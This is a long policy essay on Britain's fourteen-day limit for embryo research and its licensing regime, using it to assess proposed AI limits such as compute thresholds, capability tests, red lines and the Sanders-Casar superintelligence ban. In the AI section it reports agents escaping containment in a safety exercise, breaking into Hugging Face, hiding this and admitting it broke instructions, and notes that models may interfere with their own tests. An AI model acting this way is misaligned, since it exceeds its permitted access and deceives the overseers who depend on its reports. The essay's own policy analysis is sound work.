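In 1979, before the Warnock committee recommended its limit, the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department, concluded that research on IVF embryos could be acceptable if scientists kept them no longer than 14 days. Unlike Warnock, the board chose day 14 because implantation is normally complete by then. The department never acted on the advice, and the board closed in 1980. The two committees' agreement could mean that day 14 is a good place to stop, or only that the second committee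 adopted a respectable figure that had already been proposed.

Warnock wanted a number of days as well as a biological stage, because anybody can count to 14 but only a trained embryologist can recognise the primitive streak. Her committee wrote in its report that the subject called for a precise decision in order to calm public anxiety. A limit that only embryologists could check would have been much less reassuring, because the public was anxious about embryologists themselves.

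### A limit beyond anyone's reach

Lord Hunt's figure of two days for embryo survival in Warnock's time is too low, since Robert Edwards and his colleagues had grown embryos for five or six days by the early 1970s. Greely (2022), an American law professor who works on the ethics of biology, gives a better figure in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*. He writes that for most of the time the limit has existed, nobody could sustain a human embryo outside the body for more than about seven days, which made the limit a "truly academic issue".

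An embryo needs to implant in the womb at about a week old, and in a dish it had nothing suitable to attach to. Embryos collapsed and died well before the fourteen-day limit, so British researchers could accept the rule without giving up any experiment they knew how to do.

Even Edwards, who thought 14 days might prove too strict, was defending experiments that nobody could yet perform. After the scare of Powell's bill, scientists gave up little by promising to stop at day 14 in return for permission to do any embryo research at all.

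### The experiments of 2016

This changed in May 2016, when two teams published results that a Nuffield Council on Bioethics workshop report treats as the turning point. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz led one team at Cambridge, and Ali Brivanlou led the other at Rockefeller University in New York. They used donated IVF embryos and a culture method that the Cambridge team had first developed with mice. The researchers placed each embryo in a dish with a rich nutrient medium and a surface it could attach to, roughly as it would attach to the womb.

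The embryos kept growing until day 12 or 13 and organised themselves without any tissue or signals from a mother. Their cells sorted into the groups that would make the body, the yolk sac and the placenta, and a cavity opened where the amniotic sac would form. Few biologists had expected embryos to develop this much outside the womb.

Both teams deliberately stopped before day 14. The Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC), a British anti-abortion group, noted in *Scientists call for even weaker protection of human life* that the embryos had survived about twice as long as any before them. It wrongly said that American law required the researchers to stop. No federal statute sets the limit, but the New York team kept to it anyway. In the United States, the limit comes mainly from professional guidelines.

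The method has improved since. In 2020 a Chinese team embedded human embryos in a soft gel, which helped them keep their three-dimensional shape, and saw the first signs of a streak forming as the embryos reached the fourteen-day limit. No such rule covers monkey embryos, and two Chinese teams kept some alive to day 20 in 2019. Others reached day 25 in 2023. Many embryos still die in culture, and those that survive may not develop exactly as they would in a womb. But it is now fair to assume that human embryos could develop past day 14 if the law allowed it.

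### From 14 days to 30

The first reactions in Britain were cautious. Jonathan Montgomery, a former chair of the Nuffield Council, introduced the published views from its workshop. He said the experts there had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, he thought Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case. Warnock, by then in her nineties, was more worried about politics. She warned in The Observer that opponents would use any attempt at an extension to endanger all embryo research, and advised scientists to make full use of the days they already had.

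International guidelines changed first. Until 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research listed culturing embryos past 14 days among the things that no scientist should do. That year it took the practice off the list without setting a new limit, and asked national academies, funders and regulators to discuss the question with the public. The change had no effect on British law, but it meant that scientists who wanted a longer limit were no longer asking for something their profession's guidelines prohibited.

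Two years later the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended 28 days. Bristows' *Human embryo research*, a note by a London law firm, explains why that number is attractive. Scientists know very little about the period from day 14 to day 28, a "black box" in which many congenital disorders and miscarriages probably begin. After roughly four weeks they can learn more from tissue that women donate after a termination. Greely bases a general theory on the same point. He would set the limit at the age when scientists can get embryos from another source, which he puts at four or five weeks after fertilisation.

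The HFEA consulted on changes to the HFE Act in 2023, and in 2024 it recommended that the government extend the limit to 28 days. Right To Life UK's *HFEA propose removal of 14-day limit for experimenting on human embryos*, an anti-abortion group's response to the consultation, accused the regulator of acting as a "lobbyist for the industry it is meant to be regulating". The accusation is unfair if it means a regulator should never propose changes to its own statute, since it often knows the law's defects better than anyone else. It has more force when the change is to the one limit that reassures people who distrust the industry.

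On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) went two days further and recommended an upper limit of 30 days, after what it called the most extensive review since the limit became law. It argued that research in this period could improve IVF, reduce miscarriages and explain developmental conditions. The extra time would also help scientists to study the closure of the neural tube, the hollow tube of tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The tube normally finishes closing at about four weeks, and spina bifida can result if it fails to close. A 28-day limit might therefore end an experiment just as the tube finished closing.

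Thirty days would be the maximum. Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for the project, which the HFEA would write into the licence as an enforceable condition and monitor. A team studying how the three layers form might get 18 days, for example, and one studying the neural tube might get 29. This differs from the present rule because the publicly known limit would be only a maximum, and scientists would negotiate their laboratory's actual limit with the regulator.

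The Council's proposal also leaves the penalties unsettled. At present there is one limit, and breaching it carries ten years in prison. Parliament would have to decide whether a scientist who kept an embryo to day 22 under an 18-day licence had committed the same crime, a lesser one or only a breach of licence conditions.

Until Parliament amends the Act, the Council's report has no legal effect.

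### The public dialogue

As well as drawing on experts, the Council commissioned a public dialogue with Sciencewise, a government-funded programme that helps public bodies consult people about science. More than 200 people from all four nations of the UK took part, according to Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025), a project page updated in December 2026. The polling company Ipsos ran the dialogue with a charity and a design studio, under an independent oversight group.

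In the first phase, 129 people from 21 groups took part in conversations run with community organisations. The groups included people whom research often overlooks and people with relevant personal experience. The second phase was a Citizens' Summit, which the Council planned for up to 110 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Sciencewise puts the attendance at around 100, while one scientist who commented on the result gave 110. The participants met six times in February and March 2026, four times online and twice in Birmingham, and heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith.

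They also listened to fictional scenes about possible futures. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue* describes nine. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith, and in another, a woman and her aunt, a doctor, discuss new research into repeated miscarriage. Fiction is a reasonable way to help people imagine a law that does not exist, though the choice of scenes could easily influence their views. It is easier to write a vivid story about a miscarriage that research might have prevented than about the moral status of a three-week embryo.

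The organisers asked participants to consider, but not vote on, three options: keeping the rule, moving it to a new fixed limit, or deciding case by case. The summit instead agreed five principles. There should be a fixed limit. Research should have a clear scientific justification or potential public benefit. Oversight should be strong and open. Donors should get better information and more chances to donate. The rules should be stable but able to respond to major scientific developments.

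After hearing the case for flexibility, most participants still wanted a fixed legal limit, though they differed on where to put it. The Council's proposal partly follows their view by keeping a fixed ceiling, but it adds case-by-case decisions below that ceiling.

The dialogue gives much less support to the specific figure of 30 days. Participants named sentience and the ability to feel pain as the red line, and on any mainstream account those develop long after the first month of pregnancy. Their principle would rule out much research that nobody is proposing, but it does not help to choose between 14, 28 and 30 days. The Council took the 30-day figure from the science.

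*UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (pharmaphorum, 2026) reports Right To Life UK's objection that nobody had asked the summit to vote on scrapping the current limit. The group has a point, because without a count nobody outside the room can tell whether participants supported the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' conclusion or merely tolerated it. Still, a vote among 100 people would not have settled anything, and participants who know that a vote is coming may start to campaign when they should be listening. In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in June 2026, the Council had said that its aim was "not to advocate for a particular outcome", but six months later it was advocating one. It may well have changed its mind because of the evidence, but its critics had some reason to be surprised.

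### Three kinds of objection

Opponents of all embryo research regard both limits as wrong because they believe the embryo is a human being from fertilisation. To them, requiring scientists to destroy it by day 14 makes the wrong worse. In *British Scientists Want to Create More Human-Animal Embryos for Experimentation* (2026), an article on the American anti-abortion site LifeNews, Michael Robinson of SPUC argued that the limit had been sold as a firm boundary and that scientists now wanted to move it. He pointed out that by day 30 an embryo has recognisable human features, including a heartbeat, and asked why 36 years of research had failed to deliver the promised cures.

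Robinson is right about the boundary. Many people accepted the compromise in 1990 because it set a fixed limit, and they can fairly complain if the limit moves once it becomes inconvenient. His point about cures is only partly right. The campaign that won over MPs in the late 1980s mainly promised that doctors would be able to test embryos for inherited disease, and they now can. Robinson counts that as a harm, because clinics discard the embryos that fail the test. But scientists later presented embryonic stem cells as a source of treatments for many diseases, and the cells have so far produced far less than audiences were led to expect.

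Other critics accept embryo research but find the limit arbitrary. They ask why an experiment should be lawful on one day and punishable by ten years in prison on the next, when the embryo has hardly changed. The usual answer is that speed limits are arbitrary too. A driver at 71 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 70, but there still has to be a number. This justifies having a line and putting it anywhere in a sensible range, but it does not justify 14 days in particular, and people who rely on it will find it hard to explain what is wrong with 28 or 30. Greely, who wants a longer limit, concedes that nobody has come up with a generally satisfactory one.

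Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, suggests, more troublingly, that the rule may never have been a moral constraint at all, only a "pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She observes that it had little or no effect on scientists while they could not keep embryos alive for long, and that they started asking for an extension when keeping them alive longer began to look feasible. Her comments appear in *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, which the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, compiled for journalists.

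A sharper version of her argument is that the embryo has not changed since 1984. The primitive streak still appears at about day 14 or 15, and twinning still ends at about the same time. Better culture media have increased how much research scientists give up by obeying the rule, but if the reason for stopping was something about the embryo, that is no reason to carry on.

Supporters of an extension can reply that Warnock's limit was always a balance between the embryo's special status and what research could achieve. In 1984 nobody could study the third and fourth weeks, so allowing research on them would have had no benefit. Now it would, so the balance may be different. This is the better reading of Warnock, since the committee did recommend allowing research. But it means, uncomfortably, that any limit of this kind will be open to revision whenever scientists can show that studying embryos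 for another two weeks would be useful.

That makes the evidence of benefit crucial, and Smajdor is most persuasive on this point. The public hears about the benefits from scientists, who also stand to gain most directly from a longer limit. Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who commented alongside her, said that the question was an ethical one for society, that the public supports research into miscarriage and congenital conditions, and that 110 people is a normal size for such a summit. All of this may be true, but it doesn't address Smajdor's objection, because people who support research in the hope of treatments are relying on somebody's estimate of how likely those treatments are.

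Still, her account leaves out the last ten years. Since 2016 the rule has stopped experiments that laboratories could probably have done, and scientists have responded by writing to committees rather than quietly carrying on. A mere symbol would not have had that effect. The rule may have begun as a symbol and become a constraint once laboratories could grow embryos for close to fourteen days.

### The features that made it work

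Four features account for most of the rule's success.

- The limit is one number. Judges, donors and newspaper readers can all understand it, and an inspector can check it against the laboratory's record of the day on which each embryo was made. Other countries could copy it without copying the rest of British law.
- A physical marker stands behind the number. The streak gave people who disagreed about the embryo's moral status a reason to accept day 14 over day 10 or day 20. The proposed 30-day ceiling is weaker in this respect, because the Council's reason for going that far is what scientists hope to see, and not a change in the embryo that would tell them to stop.
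- Breaking the limit is a serious crime. The threat of prison falls on individual scientists and cannot be passed on to their employers as a business cost, and no regulator can be talked into an exception.
- The rule cost almost nothing when Parliament adopted it. The voluntary authority's cap on how many embryos a doctor could transfer cost Ian Craft pregnancies from the start, and he defied it. Nobody had a comparable reason to defy the fourteen-day rule until 2016, and by then it had been settled law for a generation.

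## Fixed limits for frontier AI

Lawmakers in Europe and California have already set numerical thresholds in AI law. A company that exceeds one must test its model, publish documents or report accidents, but may then continue. The fourteen-day rule, by contrast, requires an embryo experiment to end. Proposals for AI limits that would also require a project to stop are newer, and their drafters have found them much harder to write.

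A limit on AI can cap the computation used to develop a model, restrict what the model can do, or ban a kind of AI outright. The history of the fourteen-day rule suggests asking of any such limit whether it is set in terms a regulator can count, whether an outsider can tell if a developer has crossed it, whether it was set before anyone wanted to cross it, and what developers give up by obeying it.

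### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce any serious risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also apply the rules to a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it.

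California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. Those that earn more than $500 million a year must also publish and follow a safety framework.

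Computation is easier to count than anything else about AI. A developer can work out the size of a training run before it starts, by multiplying the number of chips by their real working speed and by the time they will run. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaches 10^26 in about 23 days. The developer therefore knows in advance when it will cross the line, as an embryologist with a calendar does. There is some room for argument at the edges. A model may learn partly from text that another model generated, and somebody has to decide whether to count the work of generating it. (The Commission's guidelines of 2025 do count it.)

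Outsiders can photograph a data centre from a satellite and estimate its electricity use, but they cannot tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' queries. Most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use for training, so the publicly available figures are estimates.

The EU and California both adopted their thresholds late. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, but researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, took about 2 × 10^25. California's figure of 10^26 was beyond any developer's reach when President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but xAI had very probably passed it by the time California adopted it. The delay hardly mattered, because a company that crosses either threshold only has to spend some staff time and disclose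 some information, so it doesn't have the reasons to defy the rules that Ian Craft had.

### How quickly a number goes stale

The 14-day limit on embryo research allows the same period of development in any laboratory and any year, whereas a fixed limit on training compute permits more capable models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If training efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26/g^t after t years. That requirement falls to 10^25 after 1/log10(g) years, or about 2.1 years if g is 3. By then, a developer that stopped just short of 10^26 could train a model about as capable as one that takes 10^27 today.

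The analysis depends on g, and the published figures for it are hard to compare. The most familiar ones describe the price of running models, which is the wrong quantity. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year, but that includes cheaper chips and stronger competition. Excluding those, they estimated efficiency gains of about threefold a year, though this figure is still based on prices rather than training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares it with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The three figures are close, but they measure different things, so their agreement is only limited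 reassurance.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is a better and more cautious guide for a law on training. It estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate in the range. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The analysis finds the cheapest model to reach each of several capability levels, fits a trend line for each level and averages the lines using weights that the analyst chose. A commenter on the version posted to the LessWrong forum thought this method overstated progress but that threefold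 was too low, which seems fair.

| Yearly gain (g) | Basis | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Epoch AI's older estimate, a halving every 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 3 | Gundlach and colleagues, from prices | 2.1 years |
| 4 | Amodei's guess | 1.7 years |
| 10 | High figure in Epoch AI's newer account | 1 year |
| 60 | MIRI | about 7 months |

The higher figures deserve more weight here than they would in an argument about scientific progress, because a safety law has to cover developers who match abilities that other models have already shown. MIRI estimates how fast the compute needed to do this falls, and developers can reduce it by, for instance, training on a stronger model's answers. If the true figure is a factor of 3 to 10 a year, California's threshold would have to drop tenfold within one to two years to keep covering models with the same abilities, whereas Britain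 took six years to turn Warnock's recommendations into an Act.

A fixed computation threshold also comes to cover too many models. The leading companies use more computation every year, so unremarkable models eventually cross the threshold and become subject to duties meant for the most dangerous ones.

### From a threshold to a cap

Some campaigners want a compute threshold that no developer may cross. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed that governments agree a hard cap of 10^27 FLOP on training any model and a cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running one. The second cap matters because a developer can get much more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer, which a training cap would not limit.

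Like Warnock, Aguirre proposed a limit that nobody was known to have reached. But the largest known models were only a few-fold short of his cap of 10^27, and developers were already building the data centres that would take them past it. Aguirre's cap would have begun to constrain developers within perhaps a year or two, whereas the fourteen-day rule did not constrain embryologists for a generation.

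A cap would also weaken at the rate g as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If they learn to do ten times as much with 10^27 FLOP, they could lawfully train a model with capabilities the cap was meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, addresses this by proposing to restrict some AI research as well as the size of training runs. It would also have governments track AI chips.

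Unfortunately, a compute cap that is meant to last has to treat an improvement in training methods as a breach, or at least as a reason to lower the cap. Parliament never had to stop anybody from improving the nutrient medium in which embryos grow, because a better medium does not make a thirteen-day embryo any older. Epoch AI suspects that most of the improvement in training may come from better data instead of new algorithms, which would probably be even harder for an inspector to police.

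### Why capability has to be inferred from tests

A capability threshold avoids this arithmetic because it is defined by the dangerous ability itself and does not depend on the cost of computation. To test whether a model can help with biological weapons, a company can ask virologists to write questions and compare the model's answers with those of experts. It might also run a trial in which one group of volunteers plans a harmless stand-in task using the model and another uses only the internet.

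A model's abilities are much harder to measure than an embryo's age. An embryologist reads the age from a log and knows from the first day when the embryo will reach the limit. Nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights. Developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word of a text, but they have to build the model to find out which skills come with that improvement. By the time a test shows that the model has crossed the limit, staff can already use it and thieves can already steal it.

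The tests also mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. A model that fails a task may only have had poor instructions, and somebody else may later get it to succeed with a better prompt, extra tools or a few weeks of further training. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. That was a sensible way to treat an unclear result, but the result would be weak evidence in a prosecution.

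Worse, unlike an embryo, a model may interfere with its own test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and were looking for answers that would complete their assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

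Developers can allow for some of this by testing early. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency as well as raw computation. It set the warning level below the dangerous level, so that a model was unlikely to pass both between two rounds of testing. The EU Act has a looser version of this design, requiring providers to test models that pass 10^25 FLOP. Triggering tests is probably the best use for a compute threshold. But calculating effective compute requires a value for g, and the estimates in the table differ widely.

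Companies wrote most of their capability thresholds before their models reached them, but they were already building those models and had strong commercial reasons to expect to cross the thresholds. To check whether a model has crossed one, an outsider needs access to the model, skilled testers and the company's cooperation.

### Red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. It leaves the drafting to governments but gives examples of what to prohibit, including letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, passing AI off as human, and building systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorisation.

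Some of these limits would work much better than others. The nuclear limit looks like the fourteen-day rule. It is easy to understand, no government admits to wanting to cross it, and generals give up little by obeying it. Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the nuclear limit would be hard to verify, because no foreign inspector will be allowed to inspect a nuclear command system. Self-replication is an ability, so a regulator would again have to infer it from tests.

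Red lines also differ in which act they forbid. The EU AI Act already bans certain practices, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly for it. The ban covers selling, supplying and using such a system but not building one, whereas British embryo law applies from the moment somebody makes the embryo.

The signatories gave governments until the end of 2026. That September, Trump again told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

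### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious attempt to write a limit into statute is a ban on superintelligent AI, which bills in the United States and Britain now seek (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The American bill has the more detailed published provisions. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their stated aim was to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

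The bill contains all three kinds of limit at once.

- It bans superintelligence permanently.
- It pauses work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define by computation. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the line is 10^25 operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had set clear rules.
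- It bans any system that shows one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These are capability thresholds, and Roll Call lists among them the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

The pause is the easiest part to enforce, but it would become less effective over time. If the department took three years to open, which would not be slow for a new cabinet ministry, then at g = 3 developers could by that point train a model just under 10^25 that was as good as one needing 2.7 × 10^26 today. The pause would have limited the size of training runs while models kept improving, and only the list of forbidden traits would restrict what those models could do.

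The sponsors changed their definition of what the ban covers in under three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sen. Bernie Sanders' office released with the announcement, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the introduced bill as covering only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The change matters because a company's lawyers could spend years disputing whether a present-day model matches people across a "broad range" of tasks, but less time disputing whether it beats them at most tasks. Both versions also cover a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, a capability that would be dangerous to test by experiment.

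The penalties would be heavier than any in embryo law. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for keeping an embryo past the limit, and companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare this with the law on unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The bill might become law before superintelligence arrives, as Lord Hunt hopes. But it is in a much worse position than Warnock's 14-day limit was in 1984, when nobody had raised money on a promise to grow embryos to day 15. AI companies have said for years that they are aiming at superintelligence, and Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

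Obeying it would be expensive too, and this divides even people who share the sponsors' fears. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who support the bill, including the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wants an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting some years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts. "Permanent" is slightly misleading, since any Congress can repeal an earlier one's laws, but he is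 right that a single country would bear the whole burden. Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

### Whether anyone can define what the ban forbids

*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the sharpest case against the bill's drafting. It points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, only once and never defines it. The bill relies instead on the precursor traits, which include anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with that capacity, even inside a company. Yet the sponsors' own press release declared that today's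 models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' account, then, the bill would outlaw products already in use, and its criminal penalties extend to people who were only reckless.

Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The two statements are hard to reconcile. If every leading model has a forbidden trait, prosecutors will have to choose whom to charge, and the fourteen-day rule worked partly because it left nobody that choice. American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to know what they forbid, and a phrase such as "greatly accelerate" would be an obvious target. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its own research, but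 it is unclear whether that increase would count as "greatly".

Some people who favour a ban accept much of this. *The problem with defining an AGI ban by outcome*, a lawyer's post on LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things as well as a person can), argues that a ban on "whatever could cause extinction" gives a court nothing to apply. It says nuclear agreements succeeded by restricting concrete precursors, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The two weights are actually yardsticks that international inspectors use to decide how small a loss they must be able to detect, and the missile figures come from an informal export-control arrangement. They still support the post's point, because officials could work to them without agreeing on what a nuclear catastrophe is.

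Others replied in the comments that the problem is smaller than it seems. Many proposals for a ban already use training compute or chips as the test, including one that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced chips. Campaigners can ask for a ban on superintelligence in five words and leave the details to the drafters, as supporters of the American ban on assault weapons did in the 1990s. Legislators could also start with a deliberately overbroad definition and narrow it as they learn more, because a perfect one may come too late.

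The proponents' best reply is to start with a broad limit, and Warnock's example offers some support for this. Her limit may have been stricter than necessary, and nobody minded at the time. But a broad limit on AI would immediately affect companies with many paying customers. The comparison with assault weapons also supports both sides, as another commenter noted. The assault weapons law had precise definitions, but they were based largely on how a rifle looked, and more powerful hunting rifles stayed on sale. Compute limits could fail in the same way if g turns out to be large.

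Congress may try something narrower. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans legislation that includes a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republicans. Banning an activity has an advantage over banning a kind of machine, because people leave records of their research and an investigator could find out who set the experiments and who approved the results. But the leading developers already have their models write code and run experiments, and a workable ban would have to specify when a useful tool becomes a researcher in its own right. Asked how his ban would do that, Casar referred to the September bill, which does not define the term.

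## The licence and how it is granted

Anyone who drafts a ban on recursive AI has to describe in advance exactly what it covers. British embryo law avoids much of that difficulty by banning all unlicensed work on human embryos outside the body and listing the activities for which the HFEA may grant a licence. Under this system of statutory licensing, an experiment that nobody foresaw stays illegal until somebody gets a licence for it. Parliament therefore did not have to guess in 1990 what scientists would want to do in 2015, provided that they were working on something that counted as an embryo.

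### What a licence can allow

A licence cannot authorise certain acts, such as breaking the fourteen-day limit. The law also bans placing an embryo with laboratory-altered DNA in a woman, with a narrow exception for preventing mitochondrial disease.

Under Schedule 2 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, a research licence can cover creating, keeping and using embryos. The work must appear to the HFEA to be "necessary or desirable" for a listed purpose. The main list has eight purposes. Four concern disease and inherited conditions: understanding serious illness, treating it, finding the causes of congenital disorders, and detecting genetic faults before implantation. The other four concern infertility treatment, miscarriage, contraception and embryo development. Ministers can add purposes by regulation.

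The list of purposes excludes little, since nearly any serious experiment on an embryo increases knowledge about how embryos develop. A second test is much stricter. An applicant must satisfy the HFEA that the research needs human embryos, so a scientist who could answer the question with mouse embryos or stem cells should fail.

Each licence covers one project, on named premises, for at most three years, under one individual whom the Act calls the "person responsible". That person has a legal duty to ensure that staff are suitable and use proper equipment, and that everyone obeys the licence conditions. A fertility clinic cannot do research under its treatment licence and must apply for a separate research licence.

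### Kathy Niakan's application

In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a developmental biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, made the first British request to edit the genomes of human embryos, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *HFEA decides in favour of genetic editing application*. She wanted to use CRISPR/Cas9, in which a guide molecule directs a cutting protein to a chosen place in the DNA. The cell often repairs the cut badly, which disables the gene, so researchers can see how the embryo develops without it. Her first target was OCT4, a gene that mouse embryos need to form the cells that become the body.

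Her laboratory already had a licence for a stem cell project, number R0162, which dated from 2005. The licence was due to expire on 26 March 2016, so she applied to renew it with gene editing added. The minutes of the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016) and the attached inspection report describe each step.

The application set out her aims, her methods and the number of embryos she expected to use at each stage. It included the information sheets and consent forms for the patients who would donate embryos at two clinics in and near Cambridge. She did not ask to create embryos, so the licence would not cover creating them.

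She also needed approval from a research ethics committee, a separate body that reviews studies involving people or their tissue. The committee had told her to wait until the HFEA licensed the new work, but the HFEA's rules required her to show ethics approval first. After several discussions the committee agreed to take her application, but it had not yet considered it when two HFEA inspectors visited on 20 October. They found the premises suitable and recorded the missing approval as a major failure to comply.

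Two outside scientists reviewed the proposal. One could not support it because they doubted that the team would get enough normal embryos at the one-cell stage, which is the best time to edit. The other questioned whether the design kept the number of embryos to a minimum, and suggested silencing genes with a method that leaves the DNA intact. Niakan answered both in writing, and some of the correspondence reached the committee only on the day of its meeting.

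Four members of the HFEA met as the Licence Committee on 14 January 2016, with a lawyer to advise them. Andy Greenfield, a geneticist, chaired the meeting, and Lee Rayfield, a bishop, was his deputy. They worked through the statutory tests in order. They accepted that human embryos were necessary because some of the genes in question are not active in mouse embryos at the same stage, and because stem cells cannot replace embryos in every respect. They preferred CRISPR to the reviewer's alternative because other studies suggested it was more efficient and precise. They found that the project served three listed purposes.

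They decided that the shortage of suitable embryos was a question of feasibility and should not affect the licence. That was generous, because an experiment that fails for lack of the right material wastes the embryos it has used. But Niakan had limited the waste by planning the work in stages. She would perfect the editing in stem cells before using any embryos, and would move to each new step only if the last one had worked.

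The committee renewed the licence for three years, on the condition that Niakan do none of the new work until an ethics committee had approved it and the HFEA had acknowledged evidence of that approval. It also asked that the project's annual returns and any future application be sent to it. Greenfield signed the minutes on 28 January, and the HFEA announced the decision on 1 February, the date also given in Grant's *Embryo Editing Gets Green Light in U.K*. The process had taken less than five months. In 2017 Niakan's team reported in *Nature* that embryos without OCT4 mostly failed to develop properly in their first week.

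If the committee had planned to refuse the application, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* would have required the HFEA to give Niakan its reasons and 28 days to respond. After a refusal, she could have asked a separate appeals committee to make the decision afresh, and then appealed to the High Court on a point of law. Renewal is not automatic. The committee's lawyer advised members that they could refuse a project their predecessors had approved if they gave good reasons for the change.

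### Who decides and who pays

Parliament wanted to stop embryologists from licensing one another, as they had in the 1980s. The HFEA's chair and deputy chair cannot be people who have ever been doctors, worked with embryos, eggs or sperm outside the body, or funded such research. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must have one of those backgrounds. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 22 January 2025* (2025) list nine lay members and five professional members as present. Three members declared work in the fertility sector, and one of them held a clinic licence. A member with an interest in a particular licence must disclose it and normally stay out of the decision, which is otherwise void.

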